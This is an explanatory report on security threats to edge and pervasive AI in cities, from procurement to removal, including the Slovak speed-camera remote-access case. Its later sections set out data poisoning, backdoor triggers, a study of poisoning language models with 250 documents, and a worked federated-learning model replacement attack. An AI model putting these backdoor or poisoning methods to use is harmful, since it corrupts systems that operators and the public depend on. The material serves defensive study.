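# Pervasive and Edge AI in Cities: Threats from Design to Decommissioning

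## What are pervasive and edge AI systems in cities, and what stages do they pass through?

Edge AI is artificial intelligence whose model runs on or near the device that gathers the data, often with a central server for training, updates and storage. Pervasive AI is spread through everyday surroundings in many small devices, so that people encounter it without choosing to use it. In cities the two overlap heavily. A bus-mounted camera that uses its own processor to detect cars in the bus lane is both. A translation app that works offline on a phone is edge AI but not pervasive AI, because its owner chooses to open it. A node is a device in the field that senses, computes or acts, and a fleet is a group of nodes that one body manages together, usually with the same software and model.

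Edge computing has no single rigid definition, and its devices range from wearable gadgets to small data centres on industrial sites, according to *SoK*, a survey of security and safety in edge AI (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, defines edge AI in its July 2026 guidance by where inference and decision-making take place. A system is edge AI if they happen on or near the device that produces the data, even if the system depends on a remote server for other things. The Centre calls such systems "often hybrid" because the devices process data locally but rely on the cloud for model updates, coordination, monitoring or fallback.

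A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, together with the arithmetic that combines them with an input. Training sets those numbers: a computer adjusts them over many examples until the outputs come close to the right answers. Inference is running the finished model on new data to get an output, such as the probability that a patch of an image shows a van. Training takes far more computing power, so vendors usually do it centrally and send the finished parameters out to the nodes. (Federated learning, in which devices learn on their own data and send back only parameter changes, is an exception.)

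### Uses and scale

Automated licence plate readers, which photograph every passing vehicle, are the largest urban example in the United States. Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026) gives three estimates of the number of cameras from Flock Safety, the leading vendor. The company told The Washington Post in August 2026 that it had more than 120,000 in 6,000 communities. Volunteers have mapped about 110,000 on OpenStreetMap, a public online map, and a private researcher's list includes as many as 175,000. About 80% of the mapped cameras are in urban areas. Flock says its network processes more than 20 billion vehicle reads a month, according to Jalopnik's *Here's The Unimaginably Huge Number Of Pictures Taken By Flock Cameras*.

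Other fleets are smaller but do more on their own. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Cameras on New York's buses catch illegally stopped cars on 76 routes, which serve over a million riders on an average weekday (Metropolitan Transportation Authority, *Automated Camera Enforcement*, updated October 2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's examples of municipal edge AI also include traffic lights with AI timing and environmental sensors that analyse their own readings.

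### One image, from the lens to a decision

The New York bus programme is a useful example because both its operators and its vendor, Hayden AI, have described the steps. Hayden AI fits a bus with a camera and an edge processor, which analyses the images on the spot. Charley Territo, an executive at the company, described the software in Mass Transit's *The New Era of AI-Based Bus Lane Enforcement and Driver Behavior Monitoring*. One layer detects vehicles. Another is a map on which the vendor has entered the city's rules, such as when a bus lane is in force, the size of a stop and how long a vehicle may stand there. If a detected vehicle meets the criteria for an offence, the processor creates an event and sends only a package of information about it, not the rest of the video.

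In New York, a model on the bus makes the first selection, and two buses must observe the same vehicle before a case goes forward. For a car in a bus lane, the limit is five minutes. The MTA then sends the video, images, plate, location and time to the city's Department of Transportation, where an employee reviews the case before a violation goes out. Fines start at $50, and the owner can ask for a hearing.

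Flock Safety's Falcon camera instead sends its images to the cloud, where machine-learning software reads the plate and analyses the vehicle's attributes, according to the company's product sheet. The platform sends police an instant alert when a vehicle matches a "hot list". Each record holds the plate text, date and time, camera location, and the make, model and colour of the vehicle, according to the City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*. The camera is still a small computer, running a modified version of Android according to Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*, and it stores images until it has uploaded them. On the vendor's description, this is clearly pervasive AI but only marginally edge AI. The distinction has limited importance for security, because an intruder can attack the camera, the connection or the server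 in either design.

### Why designers compute at the edge, and what each reason costs

This example uses an invented city and assumed round figures to illustrate the trade-offs. The city has 500 junctions with one camera at each. The cameras all come from one vendor and run the same model, which counts vehicles and pedestrians for the traffic signals and flags vehicles that cross on red. Each junction carries 10,000 vehicles a day, so the cameras classify 5 million a day in total. Ten drivers a day cross on red at each junction. The model flags them all, but it also wrongly flags one vehicle in every 10,000.

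Bandwidth is the easiest reason to quantify. At 4 megabits per second, each camera produces about 43 gigabytes of video a day, and the fleet produces about 21.6 terabytes. If each camera instead sends a ten-second clip (5 megabytes) for each of its eleven daily flags, the fleet sends 27.5 gigabytes a day, about 1/800 as much. Real poles can be busier, such as the smart traffic poles described by Donta (2026), which run plate recognition, pedestrian detection and environmental sensing at once over a limited mobile connection.

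This saving means the server has no record of what the model missed. If a faulty camera flags nobody all afternoon, the server's data look the same as if everyone had driven carefully. The city can tell the difference only by sampling raw footage or checking the counts against another source. Reviewing the 5,500 daily flags at a minute each would also occupy more than eleven people on eight-hour shifts. One in eleven of those flags is wrong, because an error rate of one in 10,000 produces 500 false flags across 5 million vehicles.

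Avoiding delay is a stronger reason for on-device processing in vehicles than in cameras that issue fines. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers nearly three metres in a fifth of a second, so a driverless taxi cannot wait on a slow connection before it brakes. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that autonomous systems may act faster than humans can intervene. People must oversee such decisions either beforehand, by testing the system and setting limits on it, or afterwards, by reviewing its logs.

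Sending fewer images off the device improves privacy, but the Centre says edge AI does not guarantee it. Local processing can expose data and models to anyone who gets into the device. Many devices also ship with cloud services switched on by default, so an operator may wrongly believe that data stays local. Checking this means monitoring where each device sends its traffic.

A junction that can work offline keeps running when the network fails. *Edge AI for Smart Cities (2025)*, a survey of 241 papers and reports, gives this as one reason edge AI suits cities, where many devices cannot maintain a continuous link to a distant data centre. However, a node that is out of contact also misses security patches and sends no logs. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, also link intermittent connectivity to reduced central logging, and add that a mix of hardware and software makes patching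 harder. Wingarz and colleagues describe the general drawback as a loss of control, because each device that holds a copy of the model is one more place where someone could tamper with it.

### Another meaning of "edge device"

Network security specialists use "edge device" differently, to mean equipment at the boundary of an organisation's network that outsiders can reach, such as routers, firewalls and virtual private network gateways. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, covers equipment of this kind that manufacturers no longer update. Such equipment need not contain AI.

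Both meanings can apply within one roadside cabinet, where a camera running a model may connect through a router that is an edge device in the network sense. They can also apply to a single product, since CISA's (2025) announcement of an earlier set of guidance listed "Internet of Things" devices (everyday objects with a network connection) alongside firewalls and routers. The same Canadian Centre led part of that work, so its publications on "edge devices" and "edge AI" are easy to confuse.

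### The life cycle

Wingarz and colleagues divide the life of an AI application into training, inference and maintenance. Those stages are enough for software, but a city also has to buy, install and eventually remove physical equipment. This gives six stages: design and purchase, training, installation, operation, updating and removal.

During design and purchase, the city decides what the system is for, and the contract fixes much of what the system will be able to do later. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises buyers to require devices that support encryption and reliable destruction of keys at this stage, years before the devices need to be wiped. The vendor may well have finished training the model before the city signs anything, because it can sell one model to many customers. Installation includes the physical work and the local settings, such as bus-lane hours and stop lengths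 in New York.

During operation, the nodes run inference and people act on the results. The Centre recommends that operators collect inference counts, confidence levels and errors, partly to catch drift, which is change over time in a node's input data that makes its model less accurate. Updating replaces software or parameters in the field and can return the system to the training stage. Removal, or decommissioning, covers the devices, data, models, accounts and contracts. The Centre singles out machine accounts that stay active after the device is removed.

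The devices in a fleet are rarely all at the same stage. Philadelphia's transit agency piloted Hayden AI's cameras in 2023 and adopted them across its system in April 2025. Mass Transit reported that the agency had 152 units on its buses and was still installing 38 on its trolleys. In New York, some routes were still in their 60-day warning period in October 2026, more than two years after the programme's launch.

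Through all these changes, the city needs to know that the model on the pole is the one it approved. It can check this with a file hash, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single parameter gives a different one. In the 500-camera city, a server can compare each camera's reported hash with the expected value and find any that differ. The vendor can also create a digital signature by combining the hash with a secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the vendor approved that exact file.

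Neither check shows that the model is good. A vendor can validly sign a model that was badly trained or that learned from corrupted data. A hash is also only as trustworthy as the device that reports it, since an intruder in full control of a camera could make it report the expected value. The usual solution is attestation, in which a protected part of the device signs a statement of what software is running, but Sen and Dasgupta point out that this needs key management and hardware that many small sensors lack.

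### The parties

At least six parties are involved in or affected by such a system. The vendor supplies the devices, the model or the service. A separate supplier may have trained the model, and an installer sets up and configures the equipment. The operator, such as a transport department or police force, runs the system from day to day. Outside users use it without running it, and members of the public pass in front of its devices.

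These roles are harder to tell apart in practice. In New York, the MTA runs the buses and administers the camera programme with two city departments; one reviews the evidence and the other collects payment. Flock Safety states in *7-day deletion by default* that customers own their data and control access, sharing and retention, but the vendor arranges the servers that store the images. Its website gives a default of seven days before deletion, whereas its *Privacy and Ethics Factsheet*, posted by the city of Westfield, Indiana, gives 30, so a resident has to ask the operator for the actual figure.

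A camera system can have many outside users. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group cited by Engadget, police as far away as Texas can search footage from Flock cameras in Massachusetts. The public often cannot tell whom to ask about a camera. Pew Research Center found that OpenStreetMap lists an owner or operator for only 12% of the Flock cameras it maps, and that the number of cameras agencies list on their voluntary transparency pages equals 36% of the mapped total.

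### Where harm comes from

A node's weaknesses depend partly on the type of AI it runs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security sorts edge AI into eight categories and names a characteristic weakness for each.

| Category | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A. Rule-based systems | Safety alarm with a fixed threshold | Someone alters the rule or threshold |
| B. Search, planning and optimisation | Traffic light sequencing | False inputs, such as wrong map data, mislead the plan |
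| C. Probabilistic reasoning | Predicting equipment failures on a power grid | Small biases in the inputs skew the estimate without an alarm |
| D. Classic machine learning | Fraud detection at payment terminals | Theft or alteration of the model file |
| E. Computer vision | Security cameras | Patterns placed in the camera's view |
| F. Deep learning, non-generative | Driver assistance | Crafted inputs, and flaws in the underlying software or hardware |
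| G. Generative AI and small language models | Devices that interpret complex commands | Malicious instructions in the input |
| H. Reinforcement learning and autonomy | Robots, drones, driverless vehicles | Tampering, crafted inputs and model compromise, with immediate physical results |

The categories overlap, as the Centre says. Each camera in the 500-camera city belongs in E and F and feeds a signal system in B. Category A involves no learning, so a city that inventories only products sold to it as "AI" will miss some of the systems the Centre has in mind.

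The other way to sort the risks is by who or what causes the harm, and four sources cover most cases. A remote attacker works over a network, and some devices have little protection against this. Engadget reports that in December 2025 the YouTuber Benn Jordan found at least 70 Flock cameras open to the internet, where anyone could watch their live footage without a password. A person at the device can use its ports and buttons. Gaines, in *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem*, counted forty-five vulnerabilities in such equipment, some in its hardware interfaces.

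Insiders can misuse systems they are authorised to use. Police officers have used Flock searches to track current and former partners, in dozens of documented cases according to 404 Media reporting summarised by Engadget. Flock replied that its own audit features had brought 15 incidents to light. Technical protection against outsiders doesn't prevent this misuse, because the officers' logins are genuine. Logs help if somebody reads them, but in most of the stalking cases the victim discovered the misuse.

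The last source is failure without an attacker. Police in Colorado have stopped drivers after plate readers confused a zero with the letter O. OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025) reports that New York's bus cameras produced hundreds of tickets for legally parked cars. Territo said the problem "had nothing to do with the AI" and was a configuration problem, which Hayden AI has since fixed. That may well be true of the model, but the city's system also included the wrong settings and the employees who were supposed to review each video before a ticket went out. The Department of Transportation declined to comment on why the employees had not caught the errors.

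## Which weaknesses are settled when a city designs and buys the system?

Hayden AI could correct the faulty settings behind New York's wrong tickets without removing the cameras from the buses, because a vendor can update settings remotely. Other faults last as long as the device. For example, nobody can add a protected chip for secret keys to a camera over the network, and opening every camera to fit one may cost nearly as much as buying new cameras. Cities make most of these choices when they write a tender and pick a product, often without discussing them.

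### Choices that are hard to reverse

A node in a public place holds secrets, such as the key that identifies it to the server. A protected chip stores that key where ordinary software cannot read it. Without such a chip, someone who steals a camera may be able to copy the key, and the damage then depends on how the vendor assigned keys. If each of the invented city's 500 cameras has its own key, the operator can cancel the stolen one and the other 499 cameras keep working. If the vendor put the same key in all of them, the thief can pose as any camera in the city, and the operator has to replace the key in every camera.

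A factory password is easier to change than a chip, but it stays in place until someone changes it. In April 2025, pedestrian-crossing buttons in several Californian cities, including Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City, began playing imitations of Elon Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's voices. These buttons play recorded messages to help blind people cross, and installers load the recordings over a short-range wireless link. The factory password was still in place, so anyone nearby who knew it could load a recording too. A product that doesn't work until the installer sets a new password would have blocked this method. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence (2026) recommends a different password for every unit, in advice that cites Russian break-ins to network cameras.

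Changing a password cannot fix some weaknesses. In the Netherlands, emergency vehicles and buses request green lights by radio, and in 2024 the security researcher Alwin Peppels found that traffic lights also responded to fake requests. The weakness is in the radio system that the junctions share, so the equipment has to be replaced, which the Dutch authorities expect to take until 2030.

A traffic-light flaw reported in Slovakia in 2020 was easier to handle because the controller could be updated and its maker, SWARCO, released an update. The flaw let a remote attacker run code on the controller without logging in. SK-CERT's government warning, *Bezpečnostné varovanie V20200602-01K* (2020), rated it 10.0, the highest score on the severity scale.

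How a device receives updates also matters. If the 500 cameras accept new software only through a cable, a crew that reaches eight poles a day needs about 63 working days, or a quarter of a year, to update them all. With a new patch every quarter, the crew would never finish. Remote updating solves this but also gives attackers a channel to attack, so the devices have to check that each update carries a valid signature.

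If only the vendor holds the key used to sign the cameras' software and the vendor goes out of business, the cameras will reject the city's software as well as an intruder's. A city can require the vendor to deposit the key with a third party, who releases it if the vendor fails, but this adds another place from which the key could leak.

The vendor also needs to support the equipment for as long as the city uses it. A city that keeps cameras for ten years but buys only five years of updates will run them unpatched for the other five.

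A manual fallback requires staff time as well as money. A signal controller can run a fixed timetable when the model or the connection fails, but only if its designers stored the timetable in the roadside cabinet. Palo Alto's fallback after the crossing-button hack was to switch off the spoken messages. The signals kept working, but blind pedestrians lost the help the buttons were meant to provide.

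### The Slovak speed cameras

In 2026 Slovakia's Interior Ministry was building a system to detect traffic offences automatically, and had promised the EU a working version under its recovery plan. The Public Procurement Office was still reviewing the tender for the roadside cameras. Soitron (2026), the IT company developing the software, said that it had bought three cameras for its own tests, and that the ministry then bought two of them to demonstrate the whole system in time. Soitron had chosen that camera model largely because it was available.

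The anti-corruption foundation Zastavme korupciu puts the price of the two cameras at €180,000. It says the ministry bought them through an existing €22 million contract for the national vehicle register, according to 24hod.sk's *Takmer 29-tisíc ľudí žiada odstúpenie Šutaja Eštoka* (2026).

The camera, called the NERO R-ONE, combines a radar speed meter with a video system. On paper, its manufacturer was SODASUS, a Cypriot company that had taken over production from a Croatian firm, NEROline. A Slovak distributor, it-s, sold the camera to Soitron. Politis' *Russian Technology Linked to 'Cypriot' Traffic Cameras in Slovakia* (2026) reports that SODASUS dates from 2021 and that the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung could find no substantial earlier business there. The Slovak news site Aktuality.sk found an old listing offering SODASUS for €12,000 on a website for ready-made companies.

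On 5 August the opposition party Progressive Slovakia warned that the cameras were probably Russian. TASR's *Opposition Again Calls on Interior Minister to Resign Over Radar Cameras* (2026) reports that the ministry and Soitron at first rejected the claim. The ministry then asked the National Security Authority (NBÚ) to examine the device, and on 10 August it ordered Soitron to remove both cameras. On 12 August the minister said that they contained Russian components and that Soitron had lied to him.

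NBÚ's *Varovanie pred významnou kybernetickou hrozbou* (2026), a public warning dated 13 August, covers the NERO R-ONE and the "Cordon" speed meters of NEROline and of Simicon, a Russian manufacturer. NBÚ had analysed one borrowed NERO R-ONE and identified five main risks:

- the true origin of the hardware and software;
- communication interfaces that differed from the documentation;
- preconfigured remote access whose settings the user could not fully see;
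- measurement software other than the declared version;
- weak protection of the software.

According to press accounts of NBÚ's technical report, the camera stored 12 Russian phone numbers, contained a 3G/4G module that its documentation did not mention, and could take commands by text message. PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Orosz telefonszámokról vezérelhető hátsó kaput találtak szlovák traffipaxokban* lists commands to restart the device, make contact and return device information. Risky Bulletin's *Slovakia finds Russian backdoor in traffic speed cameras* reports that a message from one of the stored numbers could open a command line on the camera and give access to its network. Anyone who could reach the camera's network address could watch its live video without a password.

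Secure boot, a start-up check that lets a device run only software signed by an approved party, was off, which left the camera open to altered software. Switching it on would not have removed the text-message commands, because they were part of the product's original software, which the manufacturer would have signed.

"Undocumented remote access" is a more exact term for this than "backdoor", which many reports used, because none of the findings concerned hidden behaviour in an AI model. Paganini (2026), in *Slovakia Warns of Cyber Risks in Road Speed Cameras*, also points out that NBÚ's warning did not allege a proven backdoor or active spying. The authorities have announced no evidence that the cameras sent data to Russia, and Libertatea's *Descoperire uluitoare la noile radare de pe șoselele din Slovacia* reports that NBÚ had no evidence that Russia exploited the flaws. The published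 findings do not rule out that the manufacturer stored its engineers' numbers for remote maintenance. Even in that case, the owner had a device that strangers might be able to command, and its paperwork did not mention this.

The ministry bought two cameras for testing, and the most repeated figure in the case, 279, is wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Slovakia discovers Russian backdoors in 279 new traffic cameras* described nearly 300 freshly installed cameras, and Risky Bulletin reported that the ministry had allegedly bought 279. The 279 cameras were planned in the earlier tender, which the authorities suspended before anyone installed one. The larger the order, the more a late discovery costs. At €90,000 each, the foundation's figure for the test units, 279 cameras would have cost about €25 million.

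On 6 August, Soitron denied that the cameras came from Russia. Ten days later, it argued in *Cameras could not have been controlled remotely* (2026) that no foreign party could have controlled them after 29 May, when it connected them to an isolated part of its own network. Footage from one camera had been visible at a public internet address in March, but Soitron said it was managing that camera at the time for certification. Soitron also denied lying, refunded the ministry, offered to undergo an independent audit, and promised to revise how it approves new manufacturers.

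The argument about isolation holds for the cable that joined the cameras to Soitron's network, but not for a mobile module inside the case, which would bypass that network entirely if it had a working SIM card and a signal. The ministry's spokesman told TASR that the test cameras had issued no fines and had no connection to the ministry's secure databases.

Prime Minister Robert Fico argued that two cameras cannot threaten national security, according to Brandsit's *Russian components in Slovak radars*. That is reasonable for so few cameras, but the NERO R-ONE also had a ten-year state approval, so without the warning other Slovak buyers could have ordered it with some confidence.

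### What the type approval tested

The Slovak Institute of Metrology approved the NERO R-ONE as a measuring instrument on 30 June 2026, six weeks before NBÚ's warning. Slov-Lex's *Cestné rýchlomery* (2019), an annex to the Slovak regulation on measuring instruments, sets the requirements. The meter's error may not exceed 3 km/h at speeds up to 100 km/h, or 3% at higher speeds. Laboratory staff simulate at least ten speeds, and a test car drives past at several more. Staff also expose the device to heat, cold, damp, water, dust, vibration, power dips, radio interference and static discharge, then check that its readings stay within the limit.

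These tests are sensible for an instrument whose readings lead to fines, but none of them checks for unlisted radio modules, remote logins or open video streams. The closest requirement is that nobody can change the software or the measuring characteristics without breaking a seal, and a change made by text message would leave the seal intact.

The institute also approved another speed camera, made by the Chinese company Hikvision. According to Slovenský metrologický ústav's *Certifikát typu meradla* (2026), it relied on tests in Switzerland, Bulgaria and China, and did not require anyone to keep a sample. It recorded the software as a version number and a checksum, or file hash. The camera can send offence data over FTP and HTTP, two protocols that the Lithuanian ministry advises camera owners to avoid. The report also refers to "MD5 encryption", but MD5 is a hash function, not encryption,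 and researchers have known since 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 value. The institute listed no shortcomings, and its rules gave it no reason to list any.

The Hikvision camera also detects drivers who use a phone and records whether they wear a seat belt. The approval expressly excludes those functions, which are the ones most likely to depend on a trained model. A buyer who sees the certificate might assume that it covers the whole product.

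One of NBÚ's findings, that the camera's measurement software did not match the declared version, does fall within metrology. Inspectors are supposed to compare each unit with the approved type before the police use it. Soitron said the test units had not needed this step because they were not yet measuring speeds for enforcement. An inspector who compared checksums would probably have noticed the mismatch, but only after the purchase.

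### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, with each component's version, supplier and dependencies. Modern devices contain hundreds of components that the vendor did not write. When a researcher finds a flaw in one of them, an operator with these lists can search them and find the affected devices within minutes. Without the lists, the operator has to ask every vendor and wait for answers.

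A model bill of materials does the same for a trained model. It typically records the model's version and file hash, any earlier model the vendor built it from, the training datasets, and the conditions in which the vendor tested it. If a public dataset turns out to contain corrupted images, a city can look up whether its cameras' model was trained on that dataset. A hardware bill of materials lists chips and modules.

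In the Slovak case, an accurate hardware list would have included the mobile module. An accurate software list would have included OpenVPN, a program for encrypted tunnels that PCWPlus reports was on the device, and a careful buyer would have asked why a supposedly closed system needed it. Neither list would normally include the 12 phone numbers or the disabled secure boot, because these are settings, not components. A model bill of materials would not have helped, because no model was at fault. None of these lists would have revealed an unchanged password on a Californian crossing button.

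The larger limit is that the vendor writes the list, and a company that relabels another firm's camera can relabel the components too. According to The Insider's *Cyprus-sourced road cameras for Slovakia were manufactured in Russia* (2026), the branding was reportedly changed for delivery to Slovakia. A supplier willing to do that would be unlikely to name Simicon in its component list.

Even so, a false list is more useful to a buyer than no list. Three of NBÚ's five findings were mismatches between what the paperwork declared and what the analysts found in the device, which they could identify because they had a written declaration to check against. If the contract includes the list, a mismatch is also a breach, and the buyer has grounds to return the goods.

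### What a purchase contract can demand

interez.sk's *Nakúpené dopravné radarové kamery sú významnou kybernetickou hrozbou* reports that when the ministry told Soitron to take down the two cameras, it also required the company to name the exact type of any replacement before installing it and to submit documents proving its origin, technical parameters and security. This is better than the earlier arrangement, but the NERO R-ONE also came with documents, including a state certificate that named a Cypriot manufacturer. Such requirements are more useful if someone also checks the device itself.

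| Contract demand | Check before payment | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Name the actual maker of the hardware and software | Search company registers; compare the device with similar products | Relabelled Slovak cameras |
| Declare every communication interface | Open one unit; record its network and radio traffic | Hidden mobile module |
| Set a different password on each unit | Try the factory password on several units | Californian crossing buttons |
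| Ship with secure boot on and accept only signed updates | Try to load unsigned software, which the unit should refuse | Altered software |
| Authenticate every command that changes a signal | Replay a recorded command, which the unit should ignore | Dutch traffic lights |
| Supply security updates for the whole planned life | Compare the support end date with the planned removal date | Unpatched old devices |
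| Keep working without the model or the connection | Disconnect a unit and watch what it does | Loss of the central server |

The contract also needs to give the city the right to open and test devices, to share the results with other buyers, and to return the whole order if a sample fails. Vendors may especially resist the sharing of results, because one city's bad result can reduce their sales elsewhere. Some of the technical demands are becoming part of European product security law, which will bind manufacturers whether or not a buyer asks for them.

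The timing of a requirement matters as much as its wording. On 7 August, the Slovak ministry asked Soitron to document the cameras' components and NBÚ to assess them, according to ta3's *Ministerstvo vnútra preverí pôvod nových radarov* (2026). The ministry already owned the cameras by then, and both requests would have been cheaper as conditions of sale.

### The objection that small cities cannot test devices

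A town with one IT employee cannot reverse-engineer a speed camera's software, and an outside laboratory might charge more than the cameras cost. This is a serious objection to relying on each buyer to do its own tests. Large buyers can miss problems too, as in Slovakia, where neither the national ministry that was the buyer nor its large IT contractor found the flaw.

Testing is a cost per product type, so many buyers can share it. NBÚ issued its warning less than a week after the ministry's request, and the warning applied to every Slovak operator with the same equipment. Central bodies can also assess a whole class of products. NÚKIB (2025), the Czech cyber security agency, judged that Chinese network cameras pose a high risk in the Czech Republic, and that Chinese authorities have probably (55–70%) compromised some of them to some degree. This is an intelligence judgement, not a test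 of particular devices, but a small town can use it when drawing up a shortlist.

Some checks don't need a laboratory. Journalists found the listing for SODASUS on a public website. One employee with a list of devices could follow the Lithuanian ministry's advice to change factory passwords, install updates, switch off unneeded services and look for abandoned cameras.

Shared testing also has limits, because NBÚ examined one unit and a vendor can change the software in later units or in an update. A city still has to compare what it receives with what the authority tested. Even a good test result may not be enough for a purchase to go ahead. The ministry had ordered 25 radars of another type from Soitron for €1.5 million, and it says NBÚ found no security risk in them, according to 24hod.sk's *Nadácia Zastavme korupciu upozorňuje na nákup radarov za 1,5 milióna eur* (2026). It still cancelled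 the order because it had decided to take nothing more from the company for this project.

Here too the purchase came too early, because the ministry ordered the radars before the security assessment and more than two months before they had type approval. A town can avoid this by buying one unit, sending it to the national authority and making the rest of the order depend on the result. The authority might not accept the unit, however. NBÚ examined the NERO R-ONE at a ministry's request during a political scandal, and a small town asking about a dozen parking cameras would probably have to wait.

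## How can poisoned data or a poisoned model get in?

A camera can pass every hardware test in the purchase contract and still run a corrupted model. Someone may have tampered with the training data, which is data poisoning. The supplier may have delivered a model that was already corrupted. In federated learning, a device may have sent the server a false update, which is a form of model poisoning because it changes the learned parameters directly.

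### General damage and backdoors

Some attackers want to make a model less accurate on everything, which researchers call an untargeted attack. Others want to plant a model backdoor, hidden behaviour in the learned parameters that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

General damage is easier to notice in principle, because a city can compare the model's vehicle counts with another source, but a small loss of accuracy can still last for years. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that an operator rarely knows how accurate its model could have been. If an attack holds a model at 80% when it would have reached 85%, the operator may assume 80% is the best the product can do.

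A backdoor hardly affects accuracy. Suppose the model in the invented 500-camera city ignores any vehicle with a certain sticker, and one vehicle in 100,000 carries it. Each day the cameras would miss 50 of the 5 million vehicles, while the model's ordinary mistakes already produce 500 false flags. A driver with the sticker could run a red light every morning without the server recording it.

The trigger can also be an ordinary feature of the scene. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls this a semantic backdoor and gives the example of a car whose model reads a particular advertisement as a stop sign. The advertiser puts up the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to touch the billboards. Earlier attacks, including BadNets, used a fixed pattern of pixels that the attacker had to add to each image.

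### Poisoned training data

Cities that help train a model usually supply footage of their own streets. San José collects street footage in a road-safety pilot, and a university team has used it to build a model that detects construction signs and traffic cones, according to Arias of the non-profit US Ignite. In Dubuque, Iowa, the video company Milestone and its partners trained a traffic model in the cloud on professionally annotated video, and Milestone reports that the model is 95% accurate.

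In projects like these, anyone who can alter the stored images or their labels can poison the model. A dishonest annotator could label every van with a certain logo as "no vehicle". Passers-by have less influence because they can change what the camera sees but usually not the label. A city is more exposed if it trains on photos residents send through a reporting app, since the sender often chooses both the photo and its category.

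The public web is even more open. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a web-scale dataset an attacker would need to control. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

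With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

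Souly and colleagues tested text models, so their figure of 250 doesn't carry over to a traffic camera. But whether an attack needs a fixed number or a fixed percentage of poisoned examples matters to anyone who checks training data by sampling. If 100,000 images include 250 poisoned ones, a reviewer who looks at 1,000 random images has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one. If 10 million images include the same 250, the chance is about 2.5%. The reviewer would also have to recognise the poisoned image, and a mislabelled image of a van with a sticker looks like an ordinary annotation error.

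### Models that arrive poisoned

The vendor that supplies a city's model may have built it on another company's model. An attacker at either company could poison the training data or insert a backdoor into the trained parameters, and the vendor's signature on the file would still be valid.

An acceptance test is unlikely to find the backdoor. If the city tries the model on 10,000 images from its own streets and none contains the trigger, a poisoned model scores as well as a clean one. Wingarz and colleagues give this as the reason backdoors are hard to detect in finished models. An attacker can also design a backdoor that appears only after quantisation, when the vendor stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to fit a small device. A test of the full-size version would miss it.

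Some tools search a finished model for triggers. One, Neural Cleanse, looks for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer for almost any image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say it works only for pixel patterns, and only in image classifiers with few possible answers. They add that attackers who know about such tools can evade them.

Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter language model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data. A city that retrains a vendor's model on its own footage may therefore weaken a backdoor without knowing whether it is gone.

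Another option is to run a second vendor's model on a sample of the same footage and check where the two models disagree. This works only if they weren't both built from the same poisoned model or data, which a model bill of materials could help show. It is also slow to catch a rare trigger. In the 500-camera city, a daily sample of 10,000 vehicles would include one with the sticker about every ten days, among many harmless disagreements.

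### How federated learning combines updates

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to a random selection of devices. Each device trains its copy on its own data and sends back an update, which is the difference between the new parameters and the old ones. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and starts another round. Training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds.

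Let G be the current model, uᵢ the update from device i, nᵢ the number of training examples on that device, and m the number of devices in the round. The usual method, federated averaging, calculates the new model as

G(new) = G + (n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + … + nₘuₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Devices with more data count for more. If they all have the same amount, the formula becomes a plain average:

G(new) = G + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ) / m

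The weights themselves are a weakness, because the server can't check how much data a device has. If nine cameras truthfully report 100 images each and one falsely reports 9,100, that camera's update gets 91% of the weight. The server can prevent this by capping the number of examples it credits to any device.

### The model replacement attack

Even with equal weights, one device can take over the model. For example, ten devices take part in a round, and an attacker controls the tenth. The attacker has prepared a model X that is accurate on normal images but contains a backdoor, and wants the server to end up with it.

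If the attacker simply sends the difference X − G, the server divides it by ten and most of the backdoor disappears. So the attacker sends ten times the difference, u₁₀ = 10(X − G). The formula then gives

G(new) = G + (u₁ + … + u₉)/10 + 10(X − G)/10 = X + (u₁ + … + u₉)/10

Dividing by ten cancels the multiplication by ten, so the whole backdoor survives. If the model is nearly finished, little remains of the honest updates, because by then they differ only in details and largely cancel out.

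The same thing happens with a single parameter. Suppose its value is 2.0 and the attacker wants 2.3. The nine honest devices send −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.1. The new value is 2.04 if the attacker sends 0.3, and 2.31 if the attacker sends 3.0.

The factor is ten only because the server in this example adds the full average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on a server that moved the model just a tenth of the way towards the average each round, so the factor had to be 100. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 100 simulated participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars, such as green cars or cars with racing stripes, as birds.

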